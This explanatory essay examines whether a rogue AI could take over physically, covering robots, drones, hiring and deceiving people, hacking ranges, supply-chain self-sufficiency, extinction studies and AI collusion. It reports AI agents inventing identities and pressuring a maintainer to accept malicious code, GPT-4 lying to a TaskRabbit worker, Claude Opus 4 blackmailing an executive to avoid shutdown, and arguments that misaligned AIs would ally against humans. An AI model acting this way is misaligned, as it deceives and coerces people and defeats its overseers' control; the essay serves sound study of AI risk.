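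A warehouse robot that picks up a thousand items a day and fails on 1 per cent of them will need help about ten times a day. The warehouse can tolerate this because a worker can free the robot. A rogue AI without human helpers would have to send another robot, which might also get stuck, so it would need much more reliable robots than a business does.

### Numbers and supply

The number of industrial robots in use reached 5 million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year, according to *Press Releases* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body. Factories had an average of 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, and those in South Korea had 1,066. Most industrial robots follow a fixed script. An AI that took over the welding robots in a car factory would control a great deal of force, but only within a few metres of the production line.

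Humanoids can go to more places, but there are very few of them. Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, cites an estimate of 13,000 deliveries in all of 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

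The two counts seem to disagree about how the robots are used. According to TechNode, industrial and commercial uses account for more than 70 per cent of shipments. Counterpoint Research assigns more than 60 per cent to entertainment, research and collecting training data, with 13 per cent for manufacturing and 5 per cent for warehouses and logistics. The counts may differ partly because a robot rented out to dance at events is also a commercial robot. If Counterpoint's shares are right, only about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, the need to match existing automation on speed, energy use and maintenance costs holds them back there.

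Forecasts for all of 2026 range from 50,000 to 60,000 humanoids, or up to 5,000 a month. In AI 2027, the new factories make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, 200 times as many. This shortfall is shrinking faster than any of the others, though how long production could keep growing this fast depends on factories and mines.

However many there are, these robots rely on chargers, spare parts and technicians, and few of them are protected. A humanoid with a two-hour battery has to keep recharging, so people could stop it by cutting the building's power. Mueller's objection is strongest on this point today.

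### Armed drones and autonomous weapons

An armed drone needs far fewer physical abilities than a robot worker. It doesn't need hands, it flies over obstacles that stop wheels and legs, and an explosive supplies the force. Many attack drones only have to work once. Rivière and Denain found that robots were much better at moving around than at handling objects, because small errors in position rarely matter while a robot is travelling. Drones are also far more numerous than humanoid robots. Ukraine's government says the country built more than two million drones in 2024, about forty times the total number of humanoids that analysts expect companies to ship in 2026.

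Drones would help an AI win a fight, but they wouldn't make it self-sufficient, because they can't repair a power station or replace a failed chip.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Warships have carried simple versions since about 1980, in the form of guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically because a person would react too slowly. Most of the small attack drones in Ukraine have had human pilots, but some can steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the radio link. It is unclear how often drones have attacked people on their own. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that this might have happened in Libya in 2020, but nobody has confirmed it.

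Autonomy matters for takeover mainly because it means fewer people have to cooperate in an attack. Ten thousand attacks by piloted drones require many pilots, any of whom might refuse or report an unlawful order. With autonomous drones, the few people who control the software could direct all the attacks, and so could an AI that had replaced or deceived them. But a drone that flies without a radio link is harder to hijack in the air, because an intruder would have to alter its software before take-off or fool its sensors.

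Armed forces own most of these weapons, although rebel groups and criminal gangs have built some. Soldiers store the drones, fit the explosives and decide when to launch. Governments differ on how much of this a machine may do. A 2012 US directive called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it didn't require a person to approve every attack.

A rogue AI that broke into a military network might therefore gain little if the drones it reached were in crates without batteries or explosives. An AI that an army had put in charge of its drones would be in a much stronger position, because soldiers and contractors would already be providing the energy, supplies and protection on Mueller's list. They would continue for as long as they believed the AI was following orders.

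## Could an AI act on the world through people and existing machines?

In many takeover arguments, an AI wouldn't need a body of its own. With an internet connection, it could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people, and it could operate any machine that takes instructions over a network. Soldiers who charge and arm an AI's drones because they believe the AI is following orders are already doing its physical work. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems get their first buildings through people who rent them in their own names.

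Nintil's essay *Set Sail For Fail?* avoids anything that sounds like science fiction by considering an AI that has no nanotechnology, cannot redesign itself to become much more intelligent, and manipulates people no better than the most skilled human con artist. Nintil still considers it dangerous, because it thinks fast, forgets nothing and plans well. It would begin by hacking, bribing and impersonating people, and would later have to give people orders and perhaps build robots. It would need a society in which strangers deal with each other through screens and can rent computers without showing their faces. An AI running in a data centre in the middle of the Amazon jungle could achieve nothing of interest, and one in seventeenth-century London could achieve little more.

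### Hiring people

To hire someone, an AI needs money, a way to send it, and a task that a stranger will accept. In March 2023, OpenAI described the best-known early case, from an outside research group's test of its model GPT-4. The model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and it messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the site for the model, so the case is better evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible excuse than that it could hire and manage workers on its own.

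In 2025 an AI directed physical work done by people. Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and called in people from a company named Andon Labs, at an hourly rate, to fill the shelves. The shop lost money, and Claude once told customers it would deliver their orders in person. The workers knew they were dealing with an AI, and humans had given it its money. Since February 2026, AI agents have also been able to book people for errands on a website called RentAHuman.

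An AI that was hiding from its developers would have to manage without such help. The closest human precedent is North Korea's practice of placing workers in remote IT jobs at American companies under stolen identities. Christina Chapman kept the companies' laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The scheme reached more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million, and in 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. An AI could earn wages in the same way, but the scheme depended on a person keeping the laptops in her house, which investigators found.

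### Deceiving people

An AI could use deception to get help from people who would refuse if they knew what they were doing. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were filming a television prank. The men who recruited them met them in person, which an AI couldn't do, but a convincing image may be enough. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which every colleague on screen was fake. The employee had been suspicious of the original email until the call.

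Humans planned both of those crimes. The clearest case of an AI trying something similar without instructions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise it ran 122 times in July 2026, with seven models and two simulated networks. AISI left the models connected to the internet so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Across ten of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

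In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, to which anyone can propose changes. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve its change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the change. The agent also sent files to other people, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run them. One member of the public suspected a trick and opened the code in an isolated environment.

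AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because its monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The agent was trying to complete the exercise, not to gain power. In some runs a faulty prompt had led it to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but it also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. AISI also can't tell to what extent the agent believed the people it contacted were characters in a fictional test. These doubts affect what we can conclude about the agent's motives much more than what we can conclude about its abilities. Using only an internet connection, it invented the people it needed and put pressure on a stranger. It failed because the stranger was careful, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin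 was narrow and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

A more patient attacker got further. Someone using the name Jia Tan, whose identity is still unknown, spent more than two years making useful contributions to XZ Utils, a free program that much of the internet relies on. Meanwhile, other accounts, probably false ones, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow. The maintainer eventually gave Jia Tan the right to approve changes, and in early 2024 Jia Tan used it to insert a hidden way into other people's computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it within weeks because logging in took half a second too long.

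### Persuading people

An AI can persuade people openly, without using a false name. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000.

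Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI systems moved them by 12.9. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them. They moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more, and faster, which required no unusual insight into the people they were persuading. They sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When held to human length and speed, the AI systems only tied with the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones.

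The last experiment tested whether a conversation could lead people to act. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional fundraisers. The fundraisers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

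Most of these effects had disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the humans. When they offered people in the donation experiment another £1, neither Claude nor the fundraisers detectably affected how much of it those people gave.

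Giving 21 pence to charity is hardly acting against one's own interests, so the experiment doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. But the professionals clearly lost, which removes one reason for confidence in that prediction. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and the humans trying to persuade them were strangers, whereas an AI that wanted a general to disobey the government would be competing with the general's friends and colleagues. It might also have months of daily conversation with the general, and nobody has tested what effect that has.

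### From donors to accomplices

Someone who knowingly helps a rogue AI takes a much greater risk than a donor, and an AI that searches for such people also exposes itself. Suppose it asks strangers for help that is plainly illegal. Let p be the chance that a person agrees and r the chance that a person reports it, and assume that everyone else ignores the message. The chance of finding an accomplice before the first report is

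p / (p + r).

If one person in ten thousand agrees to help and one in a thousand reports the message, the AI's chance of finding an accomplice before it is reported is 0.0001/0.0011, or about 9 per cent. After writing to 100,000 people, it can expect ten accomplices and a hundred reports. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why disguise may be more useful to an AI than eloquence. A more persuasive message raises the share of people who agree, while an innocent-looking one also lowers the share who report it. Reports don't always lead to anything. Many online fraudsters stay in business for years despite constant complaints.

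An AI could threaten people instead of finding willing helpers, but it would need something to threaten them with, and the threat would alert them that something was wrong. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 read the emails of a fictional company and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. No real person received the threat, so nobody knows whether one would have given in or reported it.

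Orders from a distance are also easier to disobey. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had a scientist instruct volunteers to give another person what looked like increasingly strong electric shocks. When the scientist was in the room, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum. When he gave his instructions by telephone, only 9 of 40 did, and some of the others gave weaker shocks than they claimed. Researchers still argue about how many volunteers believed the shocks were real, but the difference between the two conditions is large, and an AI would nearly always have to give its instructions remotely.

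### Operating connected machines

An AI can operate machines without having to persuade people. In December 2015, hackers took over the computers of electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within about six hours. Software can evidently do a lot in the physical world, but it is hard to keep control of a machine that people can reach and operate by hand.

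AISI tests how well AI systems can break into computer networks by using simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better a month later and also solved Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems.

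| AISI's report | Model | Simulated network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

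The first two networks were easy targets. AISI gave the models access at the start, nobody was defending the systems, and the models weren't penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Zero Energy is much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger protection and no deliberate way in, so the models had to find their own. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, adds that GPT-6 Astra's only incomplete run stopped because of an unrelated fault. Twelve successes out of twelve is impressive, but a model with a true success rate of only 78 per cent would still manage twelve in a row about one time in twenty, which matters to an attacker who can't risk a single failure.

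AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up mistake placed them closer to the protected systems than intended, though without any passwords. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from real life. The network was small, had no real users, and ran automatic protection but no security team. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A human team would have had about that long to notice each attack.

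Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who doesn't take the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thinks the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones. AI agents have broken into real systems, as OpenAI's did at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

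What an AI could gain by breaking into a network depends on what the network controls and who can take it back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that evidence for one step of a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the whole path, and that each barrier along the way needs its own explanation. An AI that gets into a company's network might steal money or read secrets useful for blackmail. To keep control of a power station for a month, it would also have to deal with the people who work there.

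### Turning advice into skilled work

Some of the work in takeover scenarios requires manual skill. In Yudkowsky's scenario, someone mixes proteins without knowing that they are the start of something deadly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI advice helps novices do laboratory work. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have access to the best AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques.

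Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the comparison is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Before the trial, experts and superforecasters expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others to finish. At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

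The AI group did somewhat better at the intermediate steps. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing human cells, against 55 per cent of those without AI, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

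These models are now more than a year old, and in the trial they gave advice only when asked. An AI that directed the work could watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened, whereas 40 per cent of the people with AI never showed it a picture. It could also hire trained biologists instead of students. But it would need to buy materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out, and suppliers may ask questions. A trained biologist is also more likely than a student to realise what the work is for.

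### Ruling through other people

All rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders. Each policeman obeys a dictator because he expects the others to obey. This arrangement can last for decades and then fail within hours. In August 1991, the head of the KGB and other senior Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They had the authority of their offices and the means to give orders, but the officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

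An AI with only its own persuasiveness would be in a much weaker position than those men. It would have to recruit followers one at a time, at a distance, and its influence would fade over months unless it stayed in contact. An AI that a government had already put in charge of something would start with the obedience that people owe to the government. Agent-5 in AI 2027 gains power this way, and the people who carry out its plans are mostly doing their jobs. They would also find it harder to refuse, because a soldier who disobeys what looks like a lawful order may go to prison, while the software maintainer could turn down a stranger's code without penalty.

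## Could AI systems keep running without people?

An AI that ruled through human helpers would have to keep many of them alive, because people also maintain the computers it runs on. An essay for AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all humans today would soon stop running too, because nobody would be left to operate the power stations, replace broken parts or manufacture new ones.

Ajeya Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Such a population would need robots, power stations and chip factories as well as intelligence. Whether it is self-sufficient also depends on how much work people have already handed over to it. An AI able to run every power station is not self-sufficient while human crews still run them, although Cotra allows that it might improvise.

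### From a failed chip to a quartz mine

Data centres need constant repairs. In 2024 Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips. Unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times, about once every three hours, and faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of the interruptions. If each of the 220 had destroyed a chip, the site would have lost chips at a rate of about 9 per cent a year, and half of them in seven years. Many chips work again after a restart, so actual losses are lower, but some chips need replacing.

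Suppose a chip in a data centre fails permanently. A technician pulls out the faulty server and fits a spare. When the spares run out, the data centre has to order a new chip, almost certainly made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Making it takes around three months and more than a thousand steps. The memory beside it comes from a different company, often SK Hynix in South Korea.

TSMC prints the finest patterns on its chips with machines sold only by ASML, a company in the Netherlands. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts. Inside it, a laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second to produce ultraviolet light, and extremely smooth mirrors focus that light. The laser comes from Trumpf and the mirrors from Zeiss, two German companies with suppliers of their own.

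A chip starts as part of a disc of silicon. Manufacturers melt the silicon in crucibles made from exceptionally pure quartz, most of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. The mines stopped when Hurricane Helene flooded the town in September 2024, and were producing again within weeks because people had repaired the roads and power lines. Chip factories also need helium, and data centres need copper, an estimated 30,000 tons per gigawatt according to ZNetwork, an activist website. Nobody has counted the people who keep today's AI systems running, but Cotra and Lee discuss the number in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, where Cotra guesses that it is in the tens of millions.

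If everyone vanished, the power would fail long before the chips did. Many data centres store only a day or two of diesel for their backup generators, and most grids would probably collapse within days or weeks without fuel deliveries and repairs. But solar panels can work for years with little maintenance. About 500 AI chips, at two kilowatts each, would need a steady megawatt, which might take five megawatts of panels and a large set of batteries to supply. An AI that had prepared for this could keep a small part of itself running for years on solar power and a stock of spare chips. In that time, it would have to rebuild the whole supply chain with the robots it had.

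### Control without extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have no realistic way to regain influence over the future. A takeover requires only disempowerment, so an AI could take over and still leave people working in the mines and power stations. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, adds that once such an AI had secure control, it could take as long as it liked to prepare to do without people.

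Lee, the journalist who compared AI with the scientists of the Second World War, thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and did what it told them. He expects this to become possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people, though he doubts they would accept it. They would have some power over the AI, since electricians could cut its electricity. But if the same grid supplied their hospitals and water pumps, shutting it down would hurt them too.

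If an AI needed tens of millions of workers spread across the world, it would be very hard to coerce them. Cotra points out that it might manage with threats or volunteers if it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people.

The dependence argument also assumes that the AI wants to survive and understands what its survival requires. An AI might have a goal it could achieve without outlasting humanity, or follow the orders of a person who wanted everyone dead. It might also overestimate its robots' ability to keep it running. In any of these cases, the AI might kill everyone even though it would stop running soon afterward.

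### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They didn't count disasters that left survivors who could rebuild.

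RAND found that nuclear weapons couldn't wipe out humanity, because the world's stock of a little over 12,000 warheads isn't enough to target every settlement or contaminate all usable farmland. A pandemic was more plausible, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves, with few people left to maintain its machines. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes RAND's conclusion that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". RAND couldn't determine whether AI was likely to cause extinction through a pandemic, and didn't rule it out.

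The remaining scenario was deliberately heating the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes would leave humans nowhere to live. This is less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, but an AI would have to hide its production. Making 300 million tonnes over ten years means making 30 million tonnes a year, and if 1 per cent leaked, 300,000 tonnes would escape each year. In 2018 scientists noticed unexplained emissions of only about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned refrigerant, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

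RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help and avoid detection for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer calls the task immensely challenging but possible. The study is good evidence that extinction would be slow and would require a self-sufficient AI, at least by the methods it examined. It is much weaker evidence about takeover, because an AI that already governed people wouldn't have to kill them all.

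### The industrial explosion

An AI could also wait until industry no longer needed people. It might not have to push for this, since companies would profit from automating their factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how this automation might proceed once AI can do all mental work cheaply.

At first there would be few robots, so AI would direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar argue that AI could raise physical output tenfold within a few years by giving each worker expert instructions and running factories more efficiently. Robots would then take over the manual work, including building more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this system could double in size about once a year with roughly today's physical technology. Eventually, much smaller machines might copy themselves within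 days or weeks. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings, the limits natural resources would set, and the possibility that one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

As long as AI directs human workers, it depends on people as much as before, however fast output grows. It could become self-sufficient only once robots did that work, so the yearly doubling matters most.

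The most detailed calculation of that figure comes from Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. It rests on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A version with a single industry shows the principle. Suppose the industry reinvests everything it can. Its growth rate is then

g = (1 − a − dk) / k,

where a is the share of output that it uses up as materials and energy, k is the amount of buildings and machinery it needs to produce one unit of output a year, and d is the share of that equipment that wears out each year. If a is 0.5, k is 0.6 and d is 0.1, then g is 0.73, and output doubles in ln 2/0.73, or about 0.95 years. If each unit of output needed twice as much equipment, doubling would take 2.2 years. These numbers are invented, but Binder did the equivalent calculation with American data from 2017 for 402 industries, and looked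 for the mix of industries that would grow fastest.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years counting construction time. If it reinvested only half its output, output would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because new factories are of little use without new workers. Binder assumes no inventions beyond human-level AI, which he expects to be able to operate robots. He thinks robot hardware is already good enough, since people have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s.

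Growth would be slower at first because few automated factories exist and the machines needed to build them are scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that used no fossil fuels would double closer to every two years than every one.

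### From a million robots to a billion

If a population of N₀ robots doubles every T years, then after t years there are

N = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

Growing from a million humanoid robots to a billion takes about ten doublings, which is ten years if the number doubles every year and twenty if it doubles every two years. This doesn't include the time needed to reach the first million, and companies expect to ship at most 60,000 humanoids in 2026.

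A single scarce input can limit the growth of a robot population as much as its doubling time does. The motors in most humanoid robots use rare-earth magnets. If each robot needed 3 kg of them and the world made 250,000 tonnes a year, roughly today's output, factories could build only about 83 million robots a year, even if every magnet went into a robot. The population would double yearly for about seven years, until it reached about 120 million, and then grow by about 83 million a year.

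| Assumption | Time from a million robots to a billion |
|---|---|
| Doubling every week | 10 weeks |
| Doubling every year | 10 years |
| Doubling every 20 months | 17 years |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years |
| Doubling every year until magnets run short | 17½ years |

These times assume that robots never wear out. If they lasted five years and nobody recycled the magnets, the last population in the table would level off at about 417 million instead of reaching a billion. But AI systems could recycle magnets, open new mines, or use existing types of motor that contain no rare earths. Binder similarly argues that higher mining costs would barely slow growth, because mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. Only a shortage that was very hard to work around could stop the process altogether.

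### The last tasks

Binder's calculation is about growth, and an economy can grow enormously while it still needs people. If humans had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because the people doing the other nineteen could switch to that one. That seems right, but the larger economy would still stop if those people died, so an AI that wanted to do without humans would have to automate the last few tasks too.

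Lee thinks some physical tasks may stay with humans for a long time. A robot bolted to a factory floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can carry the parts to it. Companies may therefore automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay someone to do the rest. The remaining tasks are scattered across the world, in places like a Chilean mine or the top of a telephone pole, so a small group of workers in one location couldn't do them all. Lee also points to the delivery robots made by the company Starship, which worked well when he visited six years ago. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

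He adds that factories rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chips are so valuable, and that a generally capable AI could recover the rest through trial and error.

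The American nuclear weapons programme provides a small test of this dispute. It stopped making a secret material called Fogbank around 1989 and tried to start again in the 2000s. The new batches didn't work properly, and engineers spent years finding out why. The original process had depended on an impurity that a modern cleaning step removed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so an AI that had learned everything they knew would have had the same problem. The engineers did solve it by experiment, in years rather than decades, but they had only one material to recover, and a chip factory uses hundreds.

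Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. They largely agree on what to watch: how many humanoid robots companies build, how good the robots' hands are, and how cheaply owners can repair them. Cotra would also measure how much of TSMC's work still needs human hands.

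### Nanotechnology as a shortcut

In another path in Cotra's forecast, a superintelligence designs microscopic machines that copy themselves from common elements, instead of using the billion robots. The engineer Eric Drexler made this idea famous. In 1981 he proposed designing new proteins to serve as tiny machine parts, which could then be used to build better machines. His book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", molecular machines that would join reactive molecules in chosen positions to build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

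A single assembler would be too slow to be useful. The chemist Richard Smalley calculated in 2001 that one placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material. Self-copying removes this problem. In Drexler's example, a machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds. Ten hours allow 36 doublings, so one machine becomes 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. The copies would outweigh the Earth within two days if they had enough chemicals, but Drexler noted that they would run out long before then.

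Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers could never work. He said a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so a machine would need many "fingers" to control them all. The fingers would also be made of atoms, and there wouldn't be room for them, which he called the problem of fat fingers. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

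Drexler and Smalley debated this in the magazine Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells, and enzymes both assemble molecules without them. Smalley accepted the comparison but said that enzymes work in water, and that living things can't make steel or silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, by mechanically pushing reactive molecules together, as in a miniature factory. Smalley didn't believe that pushing alone could control a reaction. Neither changed his mind or could point to a working machine of the kind in dispute.

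In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the question and found that nobody could reliably predict how fast such machines would work, how often they would make errors or what range of products they could make. It recommended experiments.

Researchers have since made progress on parts of the proposal. In 2003 a Japanese team used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another back, using only mechanical force. This is close to what Smalley doubted, though it is far slower than Drexler's machines would need to be. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester built a molecule that moves along a track and joins three amino acids in order, but it takes hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds many per second. Protein design has advanced the most. David Baker's laboratory published the first protein with a shape unknown in nature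 just before the 2003 debate appeared, and he shared the Nobel Prize for such work in 2024. Researchers now routinely use AI to design proteins, but nobody has built an assembler that can copy itself.

Bacteria show that self-copying molecular machines are possible, and some divide every 20 minutes. Smalley's objections therefore don't rule out designs close to biology, which Yudkowsky's scenario starts with. The objections are stronger against machines that could make hard materials to order. Cotra doesn't think anyone can give the nanotechnology path a very low probability, because nobody knows how fast a superintelligence could invent things. Lee suspects that this path would take decades.

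Nobody knows how to run an AI on a self-copying microbe, either. To replace the supply chain that starts in Spruce Pine, a superintelligence would have to design molecular machines that could build processors and supply them with power. A deadly microbe would be much easier to make, but an AI that released one before it had those machines would still need people to fix its servers.

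## Would AI systems with different goals side with each other against humans?

An AI that tried to take over would have to deal with other AI systems as well as people. Some of those systems might be running power stations or guarding computer networks, and each could help the AI, ignore it or report it. Copies of one model with the same goal would have an obvious reason to help each other. Systems from rival companies may have quite different goals. In AI 2027, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 do, yet they agree to work together against humans. Whether real systems would do the same depends partly on what each could gain from the others and what it could gain by siding with people.

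### What they would have in common

AI systems with different goals may still need the same things. An AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make steel both need computers and electricity, and neither will get far if its developers switch it off or retrain it to want something else. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein expects it to bring AI systems into conflict with humans, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, independence and resources. AIs with unauthorised goals would therefore share an interest in weakening human control, though each would prefer the others to take the risks.

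AI systems with different goals may also expect a better deal from one another than from people. Ruthenis argues this in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, which responds to a common proposal to control several superintelligences by playing them off against each other, for example by making each one supervise another. Some writers reply that superintelligences could form a pact by predicting each other's reasoning or reading each other's code. Ruthenis finds this plausible but thinks they could ally without it, because powerful people who hate each other often combine to exploit weaker ones. Ruthenis thinks these people manage it because they understand each other better and negotiate with each other more often, which gives them more chances to protect their own interests.

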